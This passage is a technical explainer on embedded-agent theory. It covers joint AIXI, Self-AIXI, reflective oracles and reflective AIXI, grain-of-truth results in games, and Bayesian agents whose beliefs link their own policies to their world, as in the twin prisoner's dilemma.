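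Lattimore and colleagues also supplied the proof. They take every program that predicts a wrong percept and cut off its output at the first mistake, which a computer can find because the environment is computable. The result is a program that prints one finite string and also determines where that string ends. As the history grows, the total weight of such programs becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs that print the history so far. This last step relied on an unpublished result that other mathematicians had sent to Hutter.

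Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of that result, but they prove that the sum of the squared errors is finite for any computable pattern, which also implies that the errors tend to zero. Their bound on the sum roughly quadruples with each extra bit in the pattern's description. For environments that react only to the latest action and do so within a fixed time limit, the bound grows only slightly faster than the cube of the description's length.

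They also show that under joint prediction, the sum of the ordinary errors can grow without limit on some sequences of actions, though very slowly, even if the correct percept is always 0. If the prior instead receives the actions as input, as AIXI's does, the sum never exceeds about 0.7 times the length of the environment's program, plus a constant. The unbounded growth under joint prediction rules out Lattimore and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the normalized joint prior might have a similar bound.

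Normalization also leaves no probability that percepts will end, so a normalized joint AIXI would lose the reason to avoid death that the semimeasure loss gives AIXI. It could still avoid a falling anvil if it expected low rewards after being hit.

### When the agent chooses for itself

An adversary picks the actions in these theorems, but joint AIXI would pick its own and may never produce the sequences that cause trouble. In the copying environment, for example, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. If joint AIXI did so, its history would be an endless string of 1s, which even the unnormalized prior learns quickly. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would find this policy or learn to behave well in reasonable environments generally.

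The positive theorem doesn't settle this either, since it covers only predictions about the actions the agent actually takes. To choose well, an agent must also predict what would follow from the actions it doesn't take. AIXI has the same difficulty, as the dogmatic prior showed, but its predictions about its actual percepts have much better guarantees. Wyeth and Hutter would like to prove that joint AIXI learns any environment in AIXI's class quickly while following its own policy.

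Environments that involve chance are another open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to them. *two questions about solomonoff induction*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a simple case in which a fair coin determines every other bit of a sequence and an adversary chooses the rest, and asks whether the predictor's probabilities for the coin will converge to one half.

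Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise, which converts each joint hypothesis into an environment and then weights it only by how well it predicted the percepts. The copying program would then no longer lose weight for failing to predict the actions. The resulting mixture has AIXI's protection against large total errors and also includes hypotheses in which actions are evidence. They call it "rather fascinating" but don't analyse it further.

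These results support the representation claim and show that adding actions to the hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. Joint AIXI's hypothesis class includes universes that generate an agent's behaviour, but not the process that produces joint AIXI's own choices. The results give less support to the behaviour claim, because nobody has shown that joint AIXI itself makes the fatal choices. On the foundation claim, the normalized version shows that Solomonoff's methods can learn something useful without AIXI's boundary, but the simplest repair gives up guarantees that the boundary made possible. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that this justifies Hutter's decision to invent a separate kind of prior, and Wyeth writes that "it seems MIRI had a point about this one".

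### Self-AIXI's separate beliefs

An agent can also predict its own actions without putting them in the same hypotheses as its percepts. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), call their version Self-AIXI. They include Hutter, and they wanted to replace AIXI's exhaustive planning with learning, as some game-playing programs partly do. Self-AIXI has one mixture of possible environments $\nu$ and another of policies $\pi$ that it might be following. It values an action by

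$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a),$$

where $\omega$ and $w$ are the current weights, and $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. There is a maximum only over the present action, so Rob's complaint that AIXI assumes it will always choose correctly doesn't apply. Each choice is at least as good as what the policy mixture would do on average. The mixture then learns from that choice, which can improve the next one. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

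The two sets of weights are independent. Percepts change only $w$ and actions change only $\omega$, so Self-AIXI gets no evidence about the world from its own actions. It would put the chance of having the parasite at 50% whatever it did, and would pet the kitten. Against a copy of itself, it would not treat its own next move as evidence about the copy's. The advantage is that it has essentially the same beliefs about its environment as AIXI, and can learn the copying environment whatever actions it takes. Wyeth says the separation makes little sense as a theory of embedded agency, which was not the paper's purpose.

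Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers, but they give no universal example in which this holds. Simply adding the policy to the mixture changes the mixture, which may in turn change the policy. Wyeth and Hutter report that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) uses reflective oracles to prove that a suitable class of policies exists.

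The other assumption limits how much worse the agent's later choices can be after actions it doesn't take. If each reward counts 90% as much as the one before it, the expected loss from poor later choices can be at most about 11% greater after the worst action than after the one the agent takes. Catt and colleagues consider this plausible, but Wyeth thinks that making this assumption is almost the same as assuming what they want to prove. He tried to replace it with the assumption that the agent is nearly certain it will keep choosing in the same way, but later marked his proof as broken.

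Wyeth illustrates the difficulty with an agent that wants to swim to another island. Suppose staying where it is has a value of 5, reaching the other island 10 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in because it assumes that it will then choose to swim. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming once it is in the water, it values the jump at 4 and stays on the shore, so it may never find out that it would have swum. But the cleaning robot goes back into the radioactive room because AIXI has the same confidence in its later choices, whereas Self-AIXI could learn to expect its own mistakes.

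## Reflective oracles: agents that fit inside their own hypothesis class

The proof about Self-AIXI assumes that the agent's own policy is among those it considers. AIXI can't meet this kind of condition, even with a more powerful computer. Suppose AIXI had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether any ordinary program will ever stop. It could then work out what every ordinary program predicts. But a world that contains this AIXI also contains a halting oracle, and the oracle can't answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle. A stronger oracle could answer those questions, but not questions about programs that use the stronger oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* explains that this problem arises for any oracle whose answers are deterministic.

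In the MIRI paper *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) say that AIXI's inability to model equally powerful systems "seems like a pretty fundamental flaw". They remove this limitation with an oracle that sometimes answers at random.

### A program that does the opposite of its prediction

Suppose an oracle could tell any program whether any given program will output 0 or 1. Someone could then write a program that asks the oracle about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer. Either answer would be wrong, so no such oracle can exist.

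Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, find the same paradox in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that know each other's code. If the first is going to show heads, the second can predict this and show tails, but then the first should have predicted that and shown tails too. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

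Game theory's usual answer is that both players should choose at random with equal probabilities. In game theory, though, players are special objects that the description of the game must list. Fallenstein and her co-authors wanted players to be ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds.

### What a reflective oracle answers

Their oracle answers questions about probabilities. A question consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. The program may flip coins and consult the same oracle. Let $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ be its probability of outputting 1 when it uses oracle $O$, and let $O(T,x,p)$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every question,

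$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1,\qquad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0.$$

In all other cases the oracle may give either answer or choose at random, independently each time. If $T$ always outputs 0 or 1, such a case arises only when it outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$.

Now let the contrary program ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, and then output the opposite of the answer.

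| Chance that the oracle answers 1 | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer the definition requires | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Always 0 | No |
| 70% | 30% | Always 0 | No |
| 50% | 50% | Any | Yes |
| 20% | 80% | Always 1 | No |
| 0% | 100% | Always 1 | No |

Only a fair coin flip works. If the program asked about a probability of 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 exactly 20% of the time, so that the program output 1 with probability 0.8. Other programs can still learn these probabilities by querying the oracle. For the first version, it always answers 1 at a threshold of 0.49 and 0 at 0.51. But the oracle reveals only the probability of an output, and nobody can predict the output itself.

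Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.8. A stricter version of the definition also requires a single cut-off between 0.5 and 0.8 where the answer switches from 1 to 0. If the cut-off is 0.7, the oracle has in effect assigned 0.2 of the missing 0.3 to the output 1 and 0.1 to the output 0. A program can locate the cut-off to any precision by querying the oracle at 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, and so on. The probabilities in every hypothesis then add up to one, which removes the semimeasure loss.

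### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle must answer infinitely many questions, many of them about programs that query the oracle about one another. The existence proof treats a candidate oracle as a list of probabilities, one for each question. This list determines how the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which lists the definition allows. The oracle is reflective if its own list is among them.

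For the contrary program, the list has a single entry, $y$, the chance that the oracle answers 1. The allowed answer is 1 if $y$ is below 0.5, 0 if $y$ is above 0.5, and anything from 0 to 1 if $y$ is exactly 0.5. The graph is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 0.5, and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where the allowed answer equals $y$, crosses the graph halfway down the drop. Without random answers, the graph would have a gap instead of the drop, and the diagonal would pass through it.

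For infinitely many questions, a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem replaces the graph. Suppose a rule assigns a set of points to every point of a compact, convex space. If each set is nonempty and convex, and the assignment is preserved under limits, then some point belongs to its own set. The lists of probabilities form such a space, and the sets of allowed answers satisfy these conditions.

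The proof resembles the standard proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This is no accident, because an agent can use a reflective oracle to choose its actions. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ between 0 and 1. It writes a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

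$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2},$$

asks the oracle whether this is more than one half, and takes the action that the oracle names. If action 0 pays \$20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 pays \$15, with a utility of 0.75, the probability is 0.375. The oracle answers 0, and the agent gets \$20. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm.

In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads. If the second player shows heads 60% of the time, the first player's $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so the oracle makes the first player always show heads. The second player then does best by always showing tails, which contradicts the 60%. The only consistent solution is for both players to show heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that each Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces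 it.

### How the class comes to contain the agent

The paper on AIXI replaces Solomonoff's programs with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. Each program reads the history so far and outputs the next bit. The predictor picks a program at random, favouring shorter ones, and uses the oracle to complete it if it might run for ever. It then calculates the probability that the program would have produced the actual history, and keeps the program with that probability. If it rejects the program, it starts again. Once it keeps one, it outputs that program's next bit.

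Suppose there are two programs. The first has two thirds of the weight and gives the history a probability of 1/4, while the second has one third of the weight and gives it a probability of 1. On each attempt, the predictor picks and keeps the first with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/3. It therefore ends up using the second two thirds of the time, as Bayes's rule requires.

A program with access to the oracle can carry out all these steps, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. Even in a world that always outputs whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability, the predictor gives each bit a probability of one half, which is correct. According to Fallenstein and colleagues, its predictions converge to the true probabilities in every world that a program with the oracle can generate.

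Reflective AIXI uses the same kind of hypotheses but, like AIXI, gives them its actions as input. In 2016, Jan Leike, who worked at Hutter's university, and Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, who worked at MIRI, supplied a missing proof in a paper that brought the two camps together. They showed that the agent's mixture of environments belongs to the enlarged class, and that a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for any environment in the class. Such a program can therefore compute reflective AIXI's own policy, which is the optimal policy for the mixture. A world in which another machine follows this policy is also in the class.

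This removes the contradiction in Leike and Hutter's proof about AIXI. Their adversarial environment gave no reward until the agent departed from its predicted action, and then gave the maximum reward for ever. With a reflective oracle, an environment can draw an action from the agent's policy, but it can't determine which action the agent will draw. If an agent with two actions knows it is in this environment, its only consistent policy is to choose each with equal probability, because if it favoured one, the other would be more likely to trigger the reward. It then takes two cycles on average to depart from the prediction.

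The enlarged class contains every computable environment, but it still excludes Hutter's original agent. With a suitable oracle, every member of the class is limit computable. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not limit computable, although a nearly optimal version is. Reflective oracles therefore don't refute the representation claim about AIXI as Hutter defined it, but they do show that an agent built on the same principles need not have the fault.

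### An oracle that a program can approximate

The 2015 proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a search that converges to one. At stage $k$, it has provisional answers to the first $k$ questions, each a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks whether their outputs contradict the answers. If there is no contradiction, it refines the answers and adds another question. Otherwise, it tries different answers, going back to earlier stages if necessary.

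For example, the search might start with the answer 1 for the contrary program. Once it has run the program long enough to see that the program nearly always outputs 0, the search drops that answer, and it must end up near one half. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the search returns to each stage only finitely often and the answers eventually stabilize.

This makes the oracle limit computable. It also means that a reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem, even though it answers questions about what programs output, because its random answers leave out too much information.

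Reflective AIXI benefits from this too. Its oracle randomly breaks the ties that make AIXI's exact optimum hard to compute, so an exactly optimal policy is limit computable, meaning that a computer could run an algorithm that produces better and better approximations of its behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as the main reason reflective AIXI is "an excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness".

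### What equal players can learn about each other

The enlarged class solves the grain of truth problem because each agent can give positive weight to opponents that reason as it does. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players with a grain of truth learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. Before reflective oracles, researchers knew of only small classes that satisfied the grain of truth condition, such as the simple prisoner's dilemma strategies described earlier.

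Kalai and Lehrer assume that players know which game they are playing, and Leike and colleagues show that convergence can fail when they don't. In their example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that there is an opponent. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but both have dogmatic priors in favour of their present policies and never try anything else. Convergence fails even though each has a grain of truth about its opponent.

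They get convergence by using a different agent, one based on Thompson sampling. This agent picks one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Because it sometimes picks an unlikely environment, it keeps exploring.

| What the players know | How they choose | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| The game and everyone's strategy | Optimally | Strategies exist that form an exact Nash equilibrium, even in situations that never arise |
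| The game, if it repeats endlessly | As Bayesians | They eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the other players | As Bayesians | Some priors prevent convergence for ever |
| Neither the game nor the other players | By Thompson sampling | For any margin, the chance that a player is within that margin of its best response tends to 1 |

The last result covers only the situations that the players reach, so they may be badly wrong about what would follow from a move that nobody makes. It also does little to resolve the anvil problem, because an agent that keeps exploring may destroy itself before it has learned enough.

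The result in the second row took longer to establish than the 2016 paper suggests. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, found that the earlier paper had neither constructed the required class of strategies nor proved that it met Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. The new paper does both. It also drops the earlier claim that players must know their opponents are Bayesian. Its oracles handle any finite set of actions and percepts, whereas the original ones handled only bits. Players may also have different sets of actions. The results for unknown games apply to any computable game, including games that continue forever without repeating.

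Earlier theorems had suggested that no large class could work. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, for example, added a tiny random change to the payoffs in matching pennies. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same value, and the change almost certainly breaks the tie. The players then stop randomizing, so either they fail to predict each other or one of them passes up an easy win.

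The 2025 paper gives two reasons why this argument doesn't apply. The class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle also decides how to complete the programs that never finish, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two values exactly equal. The result is therefore consistent, but it also shows how much the players' coordination depends on their shared oracle.

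### The boundary that remains

Reflective AIXI can have an exact model of an identical machine in the same room, which Rob thought impossible for AIXI. V_V's handover programs also improve, because the subroutine AGENT can be an exact copy of reflective AIXI rather than an approximation.

As in AIXI, the agent's hypotheses still treat its actions as outside inputs, and the agent plans as if it will control all its actions. Meulemans and colleagues describe reflective oracles as a solution to the grain of truth problem for "decoupled" agents, whose beliefs about the environment are separate from their policies. An ordinary hypothesis still needs fewer bits than one with a handover, so reflective AIXI has no new reason to expect that damage to its machine will change its choices.

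Completing the programs even removes one of AIXI's protections, because it leaves reflective AIXI, like the normalized joint AIXI, with no missing probability to treat as a chance of death.

Reflective AIXI has some advantage over AIXI with other kinds of damage. When radiation wipes percepts from a robot's memory, AIXI's hypothesis class may not include the fault, because no program can compute in general what AIXI will then choose. A program with the oracle can compute reflective AIXI's choice, so the fault becomes one more environment that the agent can learn about. But hardening reflective AIXI would need further work, because hardened AIXI recalculates its past choices using a fixed rule for ties, whereas reflective AIXI breaks ties at random and can't recover the results.

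Wyeth goes further and has the oracle-assisted programs predict actions and percepts together, which he calls self-reflective AIXI. Joint AIXI had trouble because its hypothesis class did not include its own choices. A reflective oracle brings them into the class, so the standard learning theorems apply to whatever the agent does. Self-reflective AIXI plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions. It also treats its present action as evidence, for example about what a copy of itself will do.

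A recent theorem shows that this kind of prediction also copes with an adversary. For the environment that copies the agent's last action, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* compares the predictor with a hybrid hypothesis, which uses the copying rule for the copied bits and the predictor's own forecasts for everything else. The hybrid is in the hypothesis class because any program with the oracle can look up those forecasts. Both give the actions the same probabilities, so the actions cancel out of the comparison. The predictor can therefore lose only a limited amount on the copied bits. If the hybrid takes 30 bits to describe, the predictor can give a correct copied bit a probability of 90% or less at most about 197 times, ignoring constant factors. Joint AIXI, without normalization, can fall short infinitely often.

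Wyeth also finds that it makes little difference whether a reflective agent has one set of beliefs about the whole history or separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. Each kind of belief is a hypothesis within the other, so the probabilities they assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate beliefs can approximately learn that it is embedded, and one that starts with a single set can learn that it is not embedded. But as with AIXI's bound on prediction errors, a constant factor may still allow a serious mistake about a one-time event.

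If a fault always swaps two commands, this agent, unlike hardened AIXI, won't learn to send one to get the other, because it chooses the action it wants carried out. But it can learn that its later actions tend to go wrong in certain situations, and plan for this.

### Unlimited computation

In the talk that presented reflective AIXI, Fallenstein pointed out that the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles. Two real programs that try to predict each other will be uncertain about facts of mathematics, such as what a long calculation will return. The oracle replaces this uncertainty with exact probabilities that the agent doesn't have to compute.

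Reflective AIXI therefore gains nothing from a faster processor, and it can't be used to determine when a weaker machine should stop computing. Wyeth and Hutter call this its main serious limitation. The approximation algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because it may take impractically long to produce a useful answer and doesn't indicate when it has produced one.

The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant that answers questions only about programs that finish quickly. This variant could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, which the post leaves to future work. Such an agent might be able to model other agents with similar limits, but nobody has shown how it would decide which calculations are worth doing.

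### Which oracle

The definition also allows different reflective oracles to answer the same question differently. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then output the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also correct, and so is answering by flipping a fair coin.

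The same thing happens when two robots approach each other in a corridor. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide. With one oracle they always keep left, with another they always keep right, and with a third each flips a coin and they collide half the time. All three are Nash equilibria. Robots that share one of the first two oracles know exactly what the other will do, but only because the oracle already fixes a convention. If one robot had the first oracle and the other had the second, they would collide until they learned from experience to avoid it.

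Wyeth suggests choosing a "cooperative" oracle for games between copies of the same agent, but had not studied this by July 2025. In their 2025 paper on games, he and his co-authors admit that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. They consider the assumption more reasonable for a single agent's beliefs about itself and its environment, and speculate that it might also suit members of a common culture.

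AIXI's definition also contains an arbitrary choice, the universal computer that determines its weights. Changing the computer multiplies each weight by at most a constant factor and leaves the class of environments the same, whereas changing the oracle can change the class itself. Every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, because if a program never outputs anything, the oracle may complete its output in any way. But no single oracle makes all of these distributions computable. Every reflective oracle gives access to all computable distributions. Whether reflective oracles have anything else in common is an open question, and nobody has found a principled way to pick the best one.

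## Bayesian agents that hold beliefs about universes containing themselves

An agent with a reflective oracle can predict its own actions along with its percepts and still belong to its own hypothesis class. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues, a team based mainly at Google that included Hutter, built a general theory on this idea. They came to it by studying groups of learning agents, where past behaviour is a poor guide to future behaviour because each agent keeps adapting to the others. To predict the others, an agent must account for their predictions about it, so it needs hypotheses in which it appears.

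### From environments to universes

Each of the agent's hypotheses is a universe that predicts both its actions and its percepts, and the agent uses both to update the hypotheses' weights, as joint AIXI does. The weighted average of all the universes, $\rho$, has two parts. The self-model, $\rho(a\mid h)$, predicts what the agent will do after the history $h$. The environment model, $\rho(e\mid ha)$, predicts what it will perceive if it then takes action $a$. One version of the agent ignores its self-model when it plans and works out the best policy for the environment model over its whole future, so Rob's complaint about AIXI's confidence in its later choices still applies. Other versions plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use the self-model to predict their actions after that. The version that plans one step ahead with a reflective oracle is, apart from technical differences, the self-reflective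 AIXI that Wyeth developed independently.

If $\rho$ gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions of the entire future converge to the true probabilities, including its predictions of the agent's own behaviour and that of every other agent. But the true universe includes the agent, whose choices depend on its prior. Adding a missing universe afterwards changes that prior, which can change the agent's choices and therefore the true universe. Adding Self-AIXI's policy to its mixture is circular in the same way. Designers need a class that already contains the universes produced by agents using that class.

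### An oracle for the agent's own predictions

Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition in two ways. The first uses the reflective oracles described above. If one or more of their agents interact with an environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce, the resulting universe belongs to the agents' hypothesis class.

The second uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about any program, whereas the inductor's oracle answers questions only about the predictor $\rho$. Each question is whether $\rho(b\mid h)$ is greater than $p$, for a given string of bits $h$, possible next bit $b$ and probability $p$. The predictor is a mixture of programs that can query the oracle, so the predictor and the oracle's answers depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that consistent answers exist for every lower semicomputable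 universal prior. As with reflective oracles, the answer may be random when $\rho(b\mid h)$ exactly equals $p$.

A reflective oracle distributes the probability missing from programs that run forever among the possible outputs, whereas the inductor leaves it unassigned. The missing probability can then represent the universe, including the agent, ceasing to exist. This restores a protection that reflective AIXI had lost, provided the agent counts such an ending as zero future reward.

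In exchange, a program must fix how many queries it may make before it produces each bit. Exact planning over an endless future can require infinitely many queries, so the agents only approximate it, looking further ahead and calculating more precisely as time passes. These approximate agents belong to their own hypothesis class. All agents that use the same inductor must also have the same prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. It is unclear whether each prior has only one consistent inductor.

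Agents that never extend their planning horizon can fail. For any fixed number of planning steps, Meulemans and colleagues construct a computable environment, and choose a universal computer for the prior, such that the agent never learns to act as well as a full planner with the same beliefs. The grain of truth condition holds in this example, so the failure doesn't come from a missing hypothesis. The result covers Self-AIXI as well as one-step agents with a reflective oracle, such as Wyeth's. It disproves Catt and colleagues' expectation that the assumption behind Self-AIXI's guarantee, a limit on the loss from poor later choices, would hold for all reasonable hypothesis classes. Wyeth had already argued less rigorously that Self-AIXI can fail, as in his example of a swimmer who never enters the water.

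### Why short programs link an agent to its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the world. An agent with beliefs about universes can link the two. For a universe made up of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, Meulemans and colleagues measure the strength of the link by

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

Here $w(\pi,\nu)$ is the prior weight of the universe, $w(\pi)$ is the total weight of all universes in which the agent follows $\pi$, and $w(\nu)$ is the total weight of all universes with environment $\nu$. If $S$ is zero for every universe, knowing the policy gives no information about the environment.

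Suppose an agent about to play a game thinks it is equally likely to follow any of 1,000 strategies. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that the other player is an exact copy of it, and otherwise treats the other player's strategy as an independent draw from the same 1,000. A universe where both players follow the same given strategy then has about 101 times the weight it would have if their strategies were independent, so $S$ is about 6.7 bits. A universe where their strategies differ has only 90% of the weight it would have under independence, so $S$ is slightly negative.

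Someone had to build the link into this prior, whereas Solomonoff's prior contains such links automatically because it gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose a decision procedure takes 1,000 bits to write down, and an environment containing a second agent with the same procedure takes 1,050. Describing the agent and the environment separately takes 2,050 bits. A single program for the whole universe can include the procedure once and run it twice, which might take 1,060 bits. Ignoring constants, the universe has about $2^{990}$ times the weight it would have if its two parts were independent.

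The theorem is that such links always exist and can be as strong as one likes, whatever universal computer defines the prior and whatever oracle the programs use, if any. It doesn't follow that every agent has a strong link with its world. The proof uses specially constructed pairs that share a subroutine, and Meulemans and colleagues extend it to other programs with shared parts, provided the shared part can be recovered from the programs' behavior. They suggest that real agents could come to resemble each other because developers may run many copies of one AI model, organisms share genes, and agents that face similar problems may arrive at similar solutions.

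A prior that links the players' strategies can help an agent predict. In the example with 1,000 strategies, the general upper bound on total prediction error in a universe with two identical players is about 13.3 bits under the linked prior and about 19.9 bits if the agent treats the strategies as independent. But a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and some strongly linked priors make exactly the same predictions as their unlinked counterparts. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the linked prior predicts at least as well on average, but this average weights each universe by its probability under the linked prior, which favours that prior.

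### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use these rewards for the agent:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose first that the agent treats the copy's move as independent of its own, and let $p$ be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth $2p$, and defecting is worth $3p+(1-p) = 1+2p$. Defecting is better by 1 whatever $p$ is, so both players defect and get 1 each.

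An agent with linked beliefs estimates the probability $q$ that the other player will make the same choice. Cooperating then has an expected value of $2q$, and defecting has an expected value of $q+3(1-q)$, or $3-2q$, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above three quarters. Against a perfect copy, $q$ is 1, so both players cooperate and get 2 each.

The agents don't need to know in advance that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues also analyse a repeated game in which each player cares only about the reward in the current round. Suppose each player initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is a copy, and that an independent player is equally likely to cooperate or defect in each of the first few rounds. A copy is certain to make the same move, so every matching move in those rounds doubles the odds that the other player is a copy.

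| Rounds in which both have defected | Chance that the other is a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 64% | 1.64 | 1.36 |

Both players defect for four rounds, then cooperate from the fifth round on. They would defect forever under a prior that gives 5% of the weight to strategies that always defect against a defector and less than about 4.8% to the players being copies of each other. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity supports a high starting belief in copies, since a universe with two identical players takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different players of similar complexity. But "always defect" is also one of the shortest strategies, so it isn't obvious that Solomonoff's prior would lead to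 cooperation.

Ordinary AIXI could also learn to cooperate. Its hypothesis class includes an environment that copies whatever AIXI does, and if this environment starts with 10% of the weight, the figures in the table stay the same. Meulemans and colleagues point out this equivalence. However, AIXI would falsely believe that its cooperation caused the other player's, while their agent treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. They also consider a high starting weight harder to justify for the copying environment. But that environment is a very short program, so AIXI might well give it substantial weight under Solomonoff's prior.

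The difference between the two kinds of belief matters more when the agents face a new game. The belief that both players run the same program still applies there, but a rule that the other player copies moves in the original game can't be used to predict play in the new one.

An agent that treats its choices as evidence would also refuse the kitten in the parasite example. Meulemans and colleagues defend this reasoning by arguing that causal decision theory suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. An embedded agent's choice is one of the events its universe produces, so ignoring what that choice reveals would make the agent's predictions worse. This is a good argument about prediction, but it doesn't show that refusing the kitten benefits the agent. Meulemans and colleagues also have a practical reason, which is that today's large AI models learn to predict their own outputs and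 their inputs in a single sequence. This makes it easier to use them to predict what usually follows an action than what the action would cause.

### When cooperation is stable

Mutual cooperation in this dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium, because each player could gain by defecting if the other's move stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which all players share an account of how their policies depend on one another, and each player's policy is the best one according to that account. If the account is that copies always act alike, each player expects that defecting would mean the other defects too, so cooperation is an embedded equilibrium.

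In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, players may disagree about what would follow from moves that nobody makes, because their beliefs only have to be correct about what actually happens. The agents in the new framework learn to play an approximate equilibrium of this kind if their priors meet the grain of truth condition and don't rule out any history. In repeated games where the players see one another's moves, know their own rewards and have the same prior, their behaviour also approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

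Outside such games, the subjective result guarantees very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The agents can correctly predict everything that happens and still be wrong about what they would gain by acting differently.

### Pessimism that an agent never tests

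This problem goes back to Soares's question about actions that never happen. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer is functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure returned a different output wherever it runs. Nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of this for a deterministic procedure, whose output is already fixed. Meulemans and colleagues replace the impossible output with uncertainty about which policy the agent is running. The agent can then consider the universes consistent with each action and choose as if its action determined which of them it lives in.

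But as the agent becomes sure of what it will do, its beliefs about other actions again depend on hypotheses with almost no weight, and it may never test them.

For example, suppose an agent can stay or switch in each cycle and considers two universes:

- In universe A, with 90% of the weight, staying pays 0.5 and switching pays 1, but the agent always stays.
- In universe B, with 10%, staying pays 0.5 until the agent first switches, and after that nothing ever pays. The agent flips a coin in each cycle to decide what to do.

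An agent with separate beliefs about its policy and its environment would expect an average reward of 0.9 per cycle from switching, and would switch. The agent with linked beliefs reasons that it switches only in universe B, where switching would mean a reward of 0 for ever, so it stays. Each time it stays, the odds of universe B halve. It soon becomes almost certain that it lives in a universe where switching gives twice as much reward, but it still won't switch. If A is the true universe, the agent meets the grain of truth condition and predicts its whole future correctly, but it gets only half the reward it could.

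The dogmatic prior described earlier has a similar effect on AIXI, but in that case the pessimism concerns only the world. Meulemans and colleagues warn that linked beliefs may make the problem worse, because departing from a policy can itself count as evidence that the agent lives in a bad universe.

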